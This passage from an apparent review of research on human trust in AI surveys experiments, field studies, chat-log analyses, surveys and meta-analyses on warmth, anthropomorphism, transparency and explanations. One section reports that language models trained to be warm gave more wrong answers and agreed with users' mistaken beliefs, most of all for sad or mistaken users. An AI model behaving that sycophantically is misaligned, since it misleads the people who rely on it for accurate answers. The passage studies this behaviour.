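| Reani and colleagues | Perceived human-likeness | Correlation of .39 | Correlation of .59 |
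| Sun and Wang | Praise, through a sense of social contact | +0.16 points | +0.27 points |
| Sun and Wang | Agreement, through less irritation | +0.25 points | No significant effect |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval, in live chats | +0.43 points | +0.45 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief that a human wrote the reply | +0.56 points | +1.09 points |

The evidence supports Glikson and Woolley's claim as a difference of degree. Having human-like features, or being taken for a person, goes with a larger difference in emotional trust than in cognitive trust. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found the same for a human-like face in an online shop. Explanations did more for cognitive trust. But most features affected both kinds of trust, and human-likeness can also make a machine seem more competent, as it did for the self-driving car with a name and a voice.

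Different immediacy behaviours seem to be linked to different kinds of trust. In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement was linked only to cognitive trust, as the claim predicts, while praise was linked more strongly to emotional trust. Responsive robots made people feel comforted, while an aid that stepped in at the right time made people trust it without any sign of affection. "Immediacy" may cover too many different behaviours to have one effect.

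The two kinds of trust are also hard to separate in questionnaires. They correlated at .45 in Reani and colleagues' data, and more strongly in McAllister's. Someone may rate a chatbot as more expert just because she enjoys talking to it, and researchers would then record a gain in cognitive trust that came from a feeling. Researchers could test this by varying a chatbot's warmth and accuracy independently, then checking whether warmth raises people's estimates of how often it is right.

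### When warmth makes a model less accurate

Warmth and accuracy may be linked in real language models. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies that another model had rewritten to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

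The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap depended on what else the user had written:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| A statement that the user is sad | 11.9 points |
| A wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |

Users who are sad or mistaken would thus get the worst answers, and they may also be the users who most want a sympathetic reply. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

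To check whether the training process itself had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Apart from the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. All five models date from 2024. Developers could try to avoid the loss of accuracy by rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

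The experiment tested models, not their users, but an example shows what could happen if warmth also makes people more trusting. In the earlier example, an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user who doesn't know which to doubt accepts 80 of the 100. Suppose a warm version gets only 73 right, and she now accepts 90 of its 100 answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
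| Original AI, 80% of answers accepted | 64 | 16 |
| Same accuracy, 90% accepted | 72 | 18 |
| Less accurate warm AI, 90% accepted | 66 | 24 |

If the AI's accuracy had not changed, her extra trust would have led her to accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. With the warm version, she accepts two more right answers and eight more wrong ones. A trust questionnaire would show the same increase in both cases.

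### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, which is hardly long enough to form an attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Some could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt on a personal or an impersonal topic.

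A more human-like chatbot did not make people more attached to it. At the same amount of use, people whose chatbot spoke in a neutral or engaging voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, so they felt less need for it and less distress without it. The difference was larger for the engaging voice (−0.11 on a five-point scale) than for the neutral voice (−0.07). People who had personal conversations were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

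The text chatbot may have been more attentive than the voice versions. An automated classifier found empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people told it more about themselves. Perhaps typed replies that address someone's worries create more closeness than small talk in a pleasant voice.

The comparison holds the amount of use constant, which may make the voices look safer than they are. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text, and those who used the chatbot for longer were more dependent on it. If a voice increases dependence by getting people to talk for longer, the comparison leaves out that part of its effect.

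People who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the study were more emotionally dependent on it (a regression coefficient of 0.13) and used it slightly more compulsively. Trust may have led people to depend on the chatbot, or people who had come to need it may have been reluctant to rate it as untrustworthy. Dependence was low for most participants, with an average of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Fang and colleagues did not record how often the chatbot was wrong, so it is unknown whether the most attached users also accepted the most mistakes.

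## Field studies, conversation records and surveys

In most experiments on trust in AI, researchers choose the system and the task, and the session lasts less than an hour. Outside the laboratory, people pick a system themselves or have to use the one their employer picked. They may use it for months, and a company usually earns money from it. Researchers study these conditions by observing people as they use a system, reading records of their conversations with chatbots, or surveying them.

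Field studies, conversation records and surveys can reveal concerns that no experimenter thought to test. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because nobody randomly assigned what each person saw. If people who get links to sources question a chatbot more often, the links may have made them doubtful, or they may have asked for links because they were already doubtful.

### Passers-by who test a robot

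Researchers at Microsoft placed small humanoid robots by the lifts in one of their buildings to give people directions. In *Are You Messing with Me?*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues tried to find out how many people actually wanted directions. A trained annotator watched videos of 71 interactions and judged whether each person might sincerely have had the same exchange with a human receptionist. When it was the robot's turn to act, people were playing with it or testing it 81% of the time, compared with 65% in a second round of 93 interactions.

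Someone who asks a robot for directions as a joke loses nothing if the directions are wrong, so the exchange involves little trust. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by giving everyone a task, but they don't show how few people might use the robot for its intended purpose.

Asking people about their intentions did not work well either. In 28 second-round interactions, the robot asked whether the person was just testing its abilities. The annotator thought the person was playing in 15 of these. Four of the 15 admitted it, six denied it, and five left. Of the 13 who seemed to need directions, five became visibly annoyed or impatient, or gave up and left. The single annotator may have misjudged some people. Andrist and colleagues expect people to play less as robots become more familiar.

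### Shop assistants that disappeared

Ben Mimoun and Poncin (2010), in *Agents virtuels vendeurs* ("Virtual sales agents"), followed up 36 animated characters that had helped customers on French websites in 2007. By December 2009, only 13 were still active. Twenty had disappeared, and companies had replaced the other three with interactive videos.

Ben Mimoun and Poncin had 20 consumers try two kinds of assistant. Anna, a character on IKEA's website, answered typed questions. The electronics shop Pixmania had video advisers who asked customers multiple-choice questions and then recommended products. The participants liked the idea of Anna, but her answers disappointed them. When someone asked where to find a wardrobe with two glass doors, Anna treated it as a question about where the shops were. Participants preferred the video advisers but found them long-winded.

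Ben Mimoun and Poncin think that Anna's human appearance and everyday language led people to expect the competence of a call-centre employee. The video advisers stated what they were experts in, so people expected less of them and were less disappointed. This fits the experiments by Crolic and colleagues, in which angry customers expected more of a human-like chatbot and were less satisfied with it.

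It is less certain that the other characters disappeared because customers were disappointed. Ben Mimoun and Poncin interviewed consumers, not the companies that had withdrawn their characters, and Anna was one of the 13 that survived. Some companies may have found their characters too expensive to maintain. Ben Mimoun, Poncin and Garnier later examined 80 characters and interviewed experts for *Case study—Embodied virtual agents* (2012), and again blamed a gap between what customers expected and what the characters could do. Language models have since fixed much of what was wrong with Anna, but a company can still give its chatbot a manner that leads customers to expect more than it can do.

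### Drivers managed by an algorithm

Unlike shoppers, who can close a chat window, workers may have to follow a system to keep earning. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' posts in online forums. The companies' algorithms assigned passengers, displayed areas with higher fares and tracked drivers' performance.

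The apps gave drivers about 15 seconds to accept a ride. They also tracked each driver's acceptance rate, and the companies could suspend drivers whose acceptance rate or passenger ratings were too low. Measuring only how often drivers accepted rides would show high reliance, but much of it came from this pressure. One driver said he accepted a ride because his acceptance rate had to be "really high".

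Whether an assignment made sense to drivers also affected what they did. One driver rejected a request from more than ten minutes away because he could see three other drivers close to the passenger and assumed the system had made a mistake. Another had driven as far as 17 miles to collect someone because he could see that few drivers were out and that he was the closest. Lee and colleagues suggest that the apps should explain such assignments, but they did not test this. It is unclear whether the request that the first driver rejected was an error, and if it was, an explanation might have persuaded him to accept a bad assignment.

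Drivers who knew more about the algorithm could also use that knowledge to avoid requests they didn't want. One had learned that Lyft searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver had been waiting, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Others who wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly payment parked among other drivers, where they were unlikely to get a request. A company therefore has a reason to keep its algorithm secret, even if a fuller explanation would earn drivers' trust.

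Laboratory experiments rarely involve this conflict of interest. When an AI helps someone solve a logic puzzle, the user and the researcher know what counts as a right answer. A 17-mile trip to collect a passenger may be right for the passenger and the company but wrong for the driver, who has to pay for the petrol. Researchers have to decide whose interests count before they can say whether a driver relies on the algorithm appropriately.

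More than half of the drivers interviewed did not let the maps of high-fare areas influence them. High fares sometimes disappeared before a driver arrived, or the app sent a driver to a passenger outside the area. One driver said he mostly ignored the maps because he had lived in the city for 35 years. Drivers could ignore the maps without penalty, so doing so is a better sign of low trust than rejecting a ride would be, although some drivers avoided high-fare areas because they thought the fares were unfair to passengers.

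Constant ratings also worried some drivers, especially those whose average fell below about 4.7 out of 5. The worry could fade with time. Over 100 rides, getting one star instead of five on a single ride lowers the average by only 0.04, and one driver said he had stopped worrying about small changes. An hour-long experiment with such ratings would show only the early anxiety.

Most of these drivers worked part-time, and many valued the flexibility of the job, so they may have minded the algorithm less than people who depended on the job for their whole income. Other studies have found similar tensions. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers, found that the company had considerable indirect control over them, although it promoted them as independent entrepreneurs. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used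 interviews and forum posts to describe how Uber drivers guessed at the system's rules, resisted the system and gamed it.

Möhlmann and Zalmanson interpret this behaviour as an attempt to regain autonomy, which is not the same as a lack of trust. A driver may believe that the algorithm is very good at finding the nearest car and still resent being told where to go. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, a later study by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, distinguishes between using algorithms to match workers with customers and using them to control workers. A single question about whether drivers trust "the algorithm" would combine their views of both uses.

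### Who owns a system and who benefits from it

People can also want a system's help but distrust its provider. In *At Home with Agents*, Rodden, Fischer and colleagues used animated sketches to show consumers a future energy grid in which software would act on their behalf. The consumers might have welcomed help with such a complicated system, but they had little faith in the energy companies that would probably supply the software.

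People were less suspicious of a working version of such software. In a two-week trial in Southampton, ten people used a program that predicted their electricity consumption and recommended the cheapest tariff for the next day. They had a budget of £30 and kept whatever was left. When interviewers asked whom the program worked for, all ten said it worked for them, though some thought it also benefited energy companies or the environment. One reasoned that a program that cut his bills could hardly be working for a company that wanted him to pay more.

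The people in the trial may have been less suspicious because university researchers had built the program and no energy company was involved. Seeing how much they saved or lost each day could also have reassured them. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered, and ten people recruited partly through personal contacts are not a representative group.

Even these users wanted to monitor the program. None of them let it switch tariffs without telling them, although they had that option. Half let it switch automatically as long as it texted them, and the others approved each change themselves. In *Tariff agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) found that people took responsibility for bad results of automated decisions when they could adjust how much they delegated. This may be fair if the user had a real choice, but a company could also add such a setting to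 shift the blame for its software's mistakes to its customers.

Suspicion about motives can be reasonable even when a system is accurate. A tenant should read an answer about her deposit more carefully if the chatbot belongs to her landlord than if it belongs to a tenants' association. In Lee and See's terms, the two chatbots may perform equally well but have different purposes. Similarly, one shopper who tried Pixmania's advisers felt that the adviser might push him towards a particular product. Experiments often remove this concern by using an invented AI, such as Theta, that has no owner with anything to sell.

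### How people question chatbots in recorded conversations

Interviews reveal people's concerns in detail but involve few people. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 98,007 English-language conversations with chatbots to see how people respond to what a chatbot tells them. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users shared publicly, from which the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded. The latest conversations are from October 2025.

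Biswas and Lin paired each of the chatbot's answers with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs. A language model then sorted the users' messages into four groups:

- *Checking* means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- *Challenging* means disputing the answer or proposing a different one.
- *Accepting* means carrying on without visibly doing either.
- *Not qualifying* covers the rest, such as replies to answers that made no checkable claim.

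Of the 368,644 messages in the first three groups, 28.7% were checks or challenges. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. To test the model's labels, a person reviewed 200 messages labelled as checks and 200 labelled as challenges, and agreed with 89% and 92% of them, respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

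The rate also depends on which conversations are in the collections. People may be especially likely to share conversations in which they caught a chatbot making a mistake. But the pairs leave out every answer the user did not reply to. If each conversation ended with an answer from the chatbot, about one answer in six is missing, along with all conversations in which the user never wrote back. A tenant who asks one question about her deposit and then withholds her rent would not appear in the data, although she relied on the chatbot more than most of the people who do appear.

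The chatbots often referred to evidence without providing it. Biswas and Lin's software found references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers that made checkable claims, but web addresses in only 1.3%. A check of a small sample suggested that about a third of the detected references were false alarms. Correcting for these would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share of answers with web addresses.

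Users may have seen more sources than the records contain. Perplexity, a search service, normally shows its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers included a web address. The records are therefore better evidence of how chatbots word their answers than of how often users had sources to check.

### What comes before a check or a challenge

Biswas and Lin compared how often users checked, challenged or accepted answers with and without a given feature. They accounted for the topic, the length of the answer, its position in the conversation and the chatbot model. For links, which were rare, they accounted for the platform instead of the exact model. A ratio of 1.83 for checking means that if users checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted without the feature, they would check about 18 for every 100 with it.

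| Feature of the chatbot's answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

When chatbots expressed uncertainty, users questioned their answers only slightly more often. This is compatible with the experiment on medical questions, in which adding "I'm not sure, but" to answers made people agree with them less often. The researchers in that experiment added the words at random, whereas a real chatbot may express uncertainty mainly on questions where the user expects no firm answer. A user may also respond to the uncertainty by looking the matter up elsewhere, which would appear in the records as acceptance if the next message raised no objection.

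The higher ratios for web addresses could easily arise because users who already doubt an answer ask for a source. The chatbot then provides a link and the user keeps asking questions, so the link precedes a check without having caused it. The records do not show whether anyone clicked on a link, so they cannot show whether sources helped people catch mistakes, as sources did for some Theta users.

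The same feature of an answer can have different associations depending on the task. When people wanted technical help, uncertain answers were associated with slightly more checking but less challenging. Someone fixing a computer may treat "this might be the driver" as a reason to ask another question. When people wanted information, refusals were associated with more checking and especially with more challenging. Visible reasoning traces tended to be associated with challenges in ShareChat and with checks in WildChat, perhaps because the two collections contain different models and users.

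Overall, the wording of an answer was a poor predictor of what the user would do next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict users' reactions and scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.55. Those based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59.

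Users checked and challenged answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most contentious tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%).

Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. Most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, leaving an effect of about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method. The records therefore don't clearly show that users who catch one mistake become suspicious of later answers, as students did after seeing an automated aid fail to spot soldiers. A conversation with many challenges may involve a suspicious user, a hard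 problem or a poor chatbot from the start, and these can't be told apart from the records alone.

The messages also do not show what people privately believe. A user may write "thanks" while thinking the answer is nonsense, or "are you sure?" when almost convinced. Biswas and Lin also did not judge whether the answers were right, so questioning 28.7% of them could be excessive if nearly all were correct, or far too little if half were wrong.

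### Trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among Chinese users

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their beliefs, including beliefs about the institutions behind a system. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. Each participant rated DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT, which is American, as well as their own trust in the government's handling of AI.

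On five-point scales, average cognitive trust was 3.58 for DeepSeek and 3.50 for ChatGPT. Emotional trust differed more, at 3.44 for DeepSeek and 3.18 for ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in cognitive trust was very small (Cohen's d = 0.13, compared with 0.38 for emotional trust).

DeepSeek's lead depended on how much people trusted the government. The table shows estimates for people whose trust was one standard deviation below and above the average.

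| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Emotional trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Emotional trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

Huang and colleagues argue that people judge an AI partly by how much they trust the institutions that govern it. Someone who thinks the government supervises AI companies well has a reason to expect a domestic chatbot to be safe. The researchers also suggest that such people see limits on what DeepSeek will discuss as protection, but they measured people's trust and did not measure views on those limits.

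Some of the questions may have measured practical differences between the two products. The measure of cognitive trust included whether the chatbot worked with few technical problems. Many people in mainland China reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network or an unofficial copy of the service, so a slow connection could lower their rating of the model. The measure of emotional trust included whether people would share their feelings and creative ideas with the chatbot. Their answers may depend on who they think will read what they type, which has more to do with the company's integrity than with feeling close to its chatbot.

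The respondents were not typical of the Chinese public. Most were students, and all had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, though not necessarily DeepSeek and ChatGPT. This requirement excluded people who distrust foreign AI enough to avoid it, so the survey may understate DeepSeek's lead among the wider public.

### Why ratings from the same questionnaire go together

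Surveys often ask people in one sitting how transparent a system is and how much they trust it, then report that the two are correlated. Part of that correlation can come from how people fill in questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, some give a product they like high marks for everything, and some remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Any of these habits can produce a correlation between the two ratings even if transparency and trust are unrelated. Researchers call this same-source bias or common method bias.

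A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a person's answering style affects both ratings equally and is unrelated to her actual opinions:

observed correlation = style share + (1 − style share) × correlation between actual opinions

The style share is the part of the variation in each rating that comes from answering style. If it is 20% and people's actual opinions correlate at .30, the ratings will correlate at .44. If the opinions are unrelated, the ratings will still correlate at .20. But random mistakes in answering weaken correlations, so a survey does not always overstate them.

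In the used-car experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people's trust was more closely related to how transparent they rated the AI than to whether they had seen its explanation.

In the Chinese survey, trust in the government's handling of AI correlated at .28 with cognitive trust in the chatbots and at .22 with emotional trust. According to the formula, answering style could produce both correlations by itself if it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Huang and colleagues tested for common method bias by checking whether a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in all the answers. The survey passed, at 32%, but the bias could still be large enough to matter.

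The finding that DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was larger among respondents who trusted the government more is more robust. Every respondent rated both chatbots, so a tendency to give high marks to everything would raise both ratings and mostly cancel out in the difference. The finding could still be biased if some respondents, wanting to appear patriotic, gave high marks to the government and DeepSeek but not to ChatGPT.

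Researchers can reduce same-source bias by taking their two measurements from different sources. They could test what users know about how a system works instead of asking whether it seems transparent, or compare answers to a trust questionnaire with logs of what people did weeks later. The direction of cause would still be unclear, because people who trust a chatbot may use it more and learn more about it as a result.

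### Bringing owners, surveillance and habit into experiments

Experimenters could test some of these influences by changing one at a time. They could show people the same answers labelled as coming from either DeepSeek or ChatGPT, to separate the effect of a chatbot's reputation from that of its quality. They could test the effect of ownership by telling some tenants that a landlords' association runs a chatbot and others that a charity does. If some of the answers were wrong, the experiment could also show whether distrust of the owner helps people catch mistakes or only makes them reject good advice.

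Surveillance is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Participants know that researchers are recording them, but they can leave, and they won't lose their jobs for ignoring the AI. An employer could randomly vary how much workers learn about the algorithm that assigns their tasks, or whether rejecting an assignment counts against them. But the employer would also control what researchers could publish, and workers might reasonably doubt a promise of confidentiality.

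Habits take time to form, and the four-week ChatGPT trial lasted longer than most experiments, but the researchers told people to use the chatbot every day. People's behaviour may also change after they learn something new about a system they already use, as it did for the Facebook users who discovered that an algorithm was choosing which posts they saw. To study this, researchers would have to follow people who already use a chatbot and record which answers they act on, including answers they never reply to.

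## Reviews and meta-analyses of the whole literature

Many experiments on trust in AI had fewer than 100 participants and used a single task, so researchers write reviews that bring their results together. In a narrative review, they describe patterns across the studies. In a meta-analysis, they convert each result to a common scale and calculate an average, giving more weight to more precise studies. The average is more precise than any single result, but it can be hard to interpret if the studies measured different things.

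### Glikson and Woolley's review

Glikson and Woolley's narrative review, which proposed the five features, covers about 150 empirical studies from 1999 to 2019. This table shows the general direction of the evidence from those years.

| Feature | Robots | Virtual AI | Embedded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangibility | Presence in the room usually helps | A visible character usually helps | Discovering a hidden algorithm can cause anger |
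| Transparency | Little evidence | Explanations usually help | Explanations can help, but too much detail can do harm |
| Reliability | Errors lower trust, but people may still comply | Errors lower trust | Errors lower trust, which may recover slowly |
| Immediacy behaviours | Responsiveness usually helps | Personalisation usually helps | Well-timed help can raise trust |
| Anthropomorphism | Can increase liking or cause unease | Can raise emotional trust, but also expectations | Rarely applies |

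A table like this can show the direction of an effect but not its size. Most of the studies were also small and brief.

Glikson and Woolley often had to infer which kind of trust a study had measured, and this could have influenced their main conclusion. Researchers who give a robot a human face tend to ask whether people like it, while those who vary its error rate tend to ask whether people think it is competent. A reviewer would then link human-likeness to emotional trust and reliability to cognitive trust, even if each feature affected both. Experiments that measured both kinds of trust have mostly found that each feature affects both, but to different degrees.

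The review also predates today's chatbots. In the older studies, a robot and a shopping program differed in both form and ability, so it was hard to tell which difference affected trust. Researchers could now use the same language model in a robot, a chat window and a search box, varying the form while keeping the ability constant.

Li and Hahn's *Review of Research on Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar list of important features: transparency, reliability, performance and anthropomorphism. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because reviews of the same field tend to draw on many of the same experiments.

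Neither list ranks the features by how much they matter. A meta-analysis can do this if enough studies have tested each feature. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, in which Hancock and colleagues (2011) estimated how much human, robot and environmental factors influence trust in robots. They concluded that changing a robot's design could help correct poorly calibrated trust. Their estimates concern robots from before 2011, so they are a poor guide to how reliability compares with explanations or warmth in a chatbot.

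### How trust changes with experience

Glikson and Woolley found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise as people work with them, while trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall. This may be because people are wary of an unfamiliar machine moving around them but expect software to be accurate. The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers, for example, assumed that their automated aid was reliable until they saw it make mistakes.

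People's starting expectations could produce this pattern even if the form of AI made no difference to how they learn. Suppose two people use a system that is right 80% of the time. One expects it to be right 60% of the time and the other expects 95%, and each holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier answers. They then see 20 answers, 16 of them right:

low expectations: (12 + 16) / 40 = 70%

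high expectations: (19 + 16) / 40 = 87.5%

After seeing the same answers, the first person trusts the AI more and the second trusts it less. Both people's trust is now better calibrated, so a fall in trust may mean that people are learning.

The choice of experiments may exaggerate the contrast. Researchers who test software often program it to make mistakes, which gives people a reason to lose trust. Trust in software also doesn't always fall over time. In experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, people thought a system that found faces was getting worse and a system that sorted textbook passages was getting better, although neither had changed. To separate the effect of the AI's form from the effect of people's expectations, researchers would have to tell users of a robot and users of a chatbot the same thing about the system's accuracy, then follow both groups for weeks.

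### How closely explanations and trust go together

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies that they had selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. They report four main figures:

- The average correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.
- The 95% confidence interval is 0.174 to 0.218. This shows how precisely the studies pin down the average.
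- I² is 78%. This is the share of the variation between the studies' results that goes beyond what chance would produce.
- τ² ("tau-squared") is 0.009. This is the variance of the true correlations, meaning those the studies would find if each had an unlimited number of participants.

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust, which is not negligible. If half the people in an experiment saw an explanation, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that their average trust was 0.40 standard deviations higher than the other half's. A randomly chosen person who saw the explanation would trust the system more than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time. PaperTrail had an effect of about the same size, but it lowered trust.

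The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average. A designer who wants to know what to expect in a new setting needs the spread of the true correlations. Their standard deviation is the square root of 0.009, or about 0.095. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie in this range:

0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095 = 0.01 to 0.38

Explanations may therefore have almost no relationship with trust in one setting and a relationship twice as strong as the average in another.

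Such differences between studies are called heterogeneity. Researchers most often report it using I², but I² also depends on how large the studies are. Atf and Lewis's figures imply that a typical study had about 400 participants. If the true correlations varied as much but each study had only 100 participants, chance would account for more of the variation and I² would be about 47%. τ² does not depend on study size in this way, so it is a better measure of how much the true effect varies.

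The average is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation. They describe 17 as focusing on data governance and ethics. It is unclear how such studies could each supply a correlation between explainability and trust.

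The reporting is also inconsistent. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results, where they define weak as 0.1 to 0.3. They also report a second average, 0.194, with a test statistic that implies a confidence interval more than twice as wide as the one they print. The two averages are almost the same, so this does not change the conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the third decimal place.

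A more serious problem is that a correlation between explainability and trust doesn't always measure the effect of adding explanations. In an experiment that adds them, it does, but in a survey it may only show that people who rate a system as easy to understand also rate it as trustworthy, which can partly reflect how they tend to answer rating questions. If many of the 90 studies correlated ratings, the average could overstate how much trust a company would gain by adding explanations.

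Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias, which arises when journals publish mostly positive results. They plotted each study's result against its precision, and the plot looked symmetrical. It would probably have had a gap on one side if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. This check cannot detect a bias that affects large and small studies alike, such as bias from people's answering style.

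Atf and Lewis define trust as confidence and predictability and leave out its emotional side, so their result cannot show whether transparency mainly affects cognitive trust, as Glikson and Woolley proposed. It also mostly concerns older kinds of AI, since they did not focus on systems that generate text or images.

### Counting studies of clinicians

Averages across many kinds of users may not apply to doctors, who have expert knowledge and are responsible for their patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that had tested explanations on practising clinicians. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. All ten mainly measured cognitive trust, and two also measured emotional trust.

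The count of five to three is weak evidence, because it gives very different studies equal weight. One of the three that found no effect had only two physicians. Another used radiologists' confidence in their classifications of knee images as a stand-in for trust.

Some of the five positive results came from asking clinicians for their views, not from comparing those who saw explanations with those who did not. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. In another, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, while about 10% disagreed. People may not know what changed their trust, and they can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

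The two studies with mixed results show more about how clinicians use explanations. Naiseh and colleagues (2021) watched physicians and pharmacists use an AI for decisions about cancer drugs. Some read the explanations only to confirm what they already thought, and others skipped them because they found them long, repetitive or irrelevant. Clinicians would probably skip longer explanations more often. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them spot the wrong ones.

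### Whether explanations improve decisions

Meta-analyses of performance measure whether people make more correct decisions when they see explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between set answers, so researchers could count the correct ones. Haag included only experiments that compared separate groups, because people who try several versions of a system may get better with practice.

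To combine tasks of different difficulty, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the same measure and found only nine suitable articles. The last column of the table converts each difference into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations is more accurate than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. If explanations made no difference, this chance would be 50%.

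| AI with explanations, compared with | Meta-analysis | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Chance of being more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 66% |
| No AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| AI alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 52% |
| AI alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 53% |

People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did clearly better than people with no AI, but hardly better than people who saw only the answers. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the answers raises accuracy by about one point.

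The average gain over AI alone was nearly the same in both meta-analyses. It was statistically significant only in the 2026 one, because Haag had far more data (7,706 participants, compared with 999 observations in the 2022 one). The results are not independent, since some articles appear in both.

They also differed on what counted as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores, while Haag treated an AI that showed its confidence as giving advice without an explanation. The difference could matter because confidence scores may help people when explanations add nothing further, as they did with the beer reviews.

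Haag's small average gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias using a standard checklist. Common concerns were that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups, had excluded participants afterwards, or had not published an analysis plan in advance. The average gain over AI alone was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just included zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

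We would expect this pattern if some researchers, perhaps unintentionally, made choices that favoured explanations. But only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern also did not appear in the comparison with no AI, where gains were larger in studies with a low risk of bias than in those with some concerns about bias.

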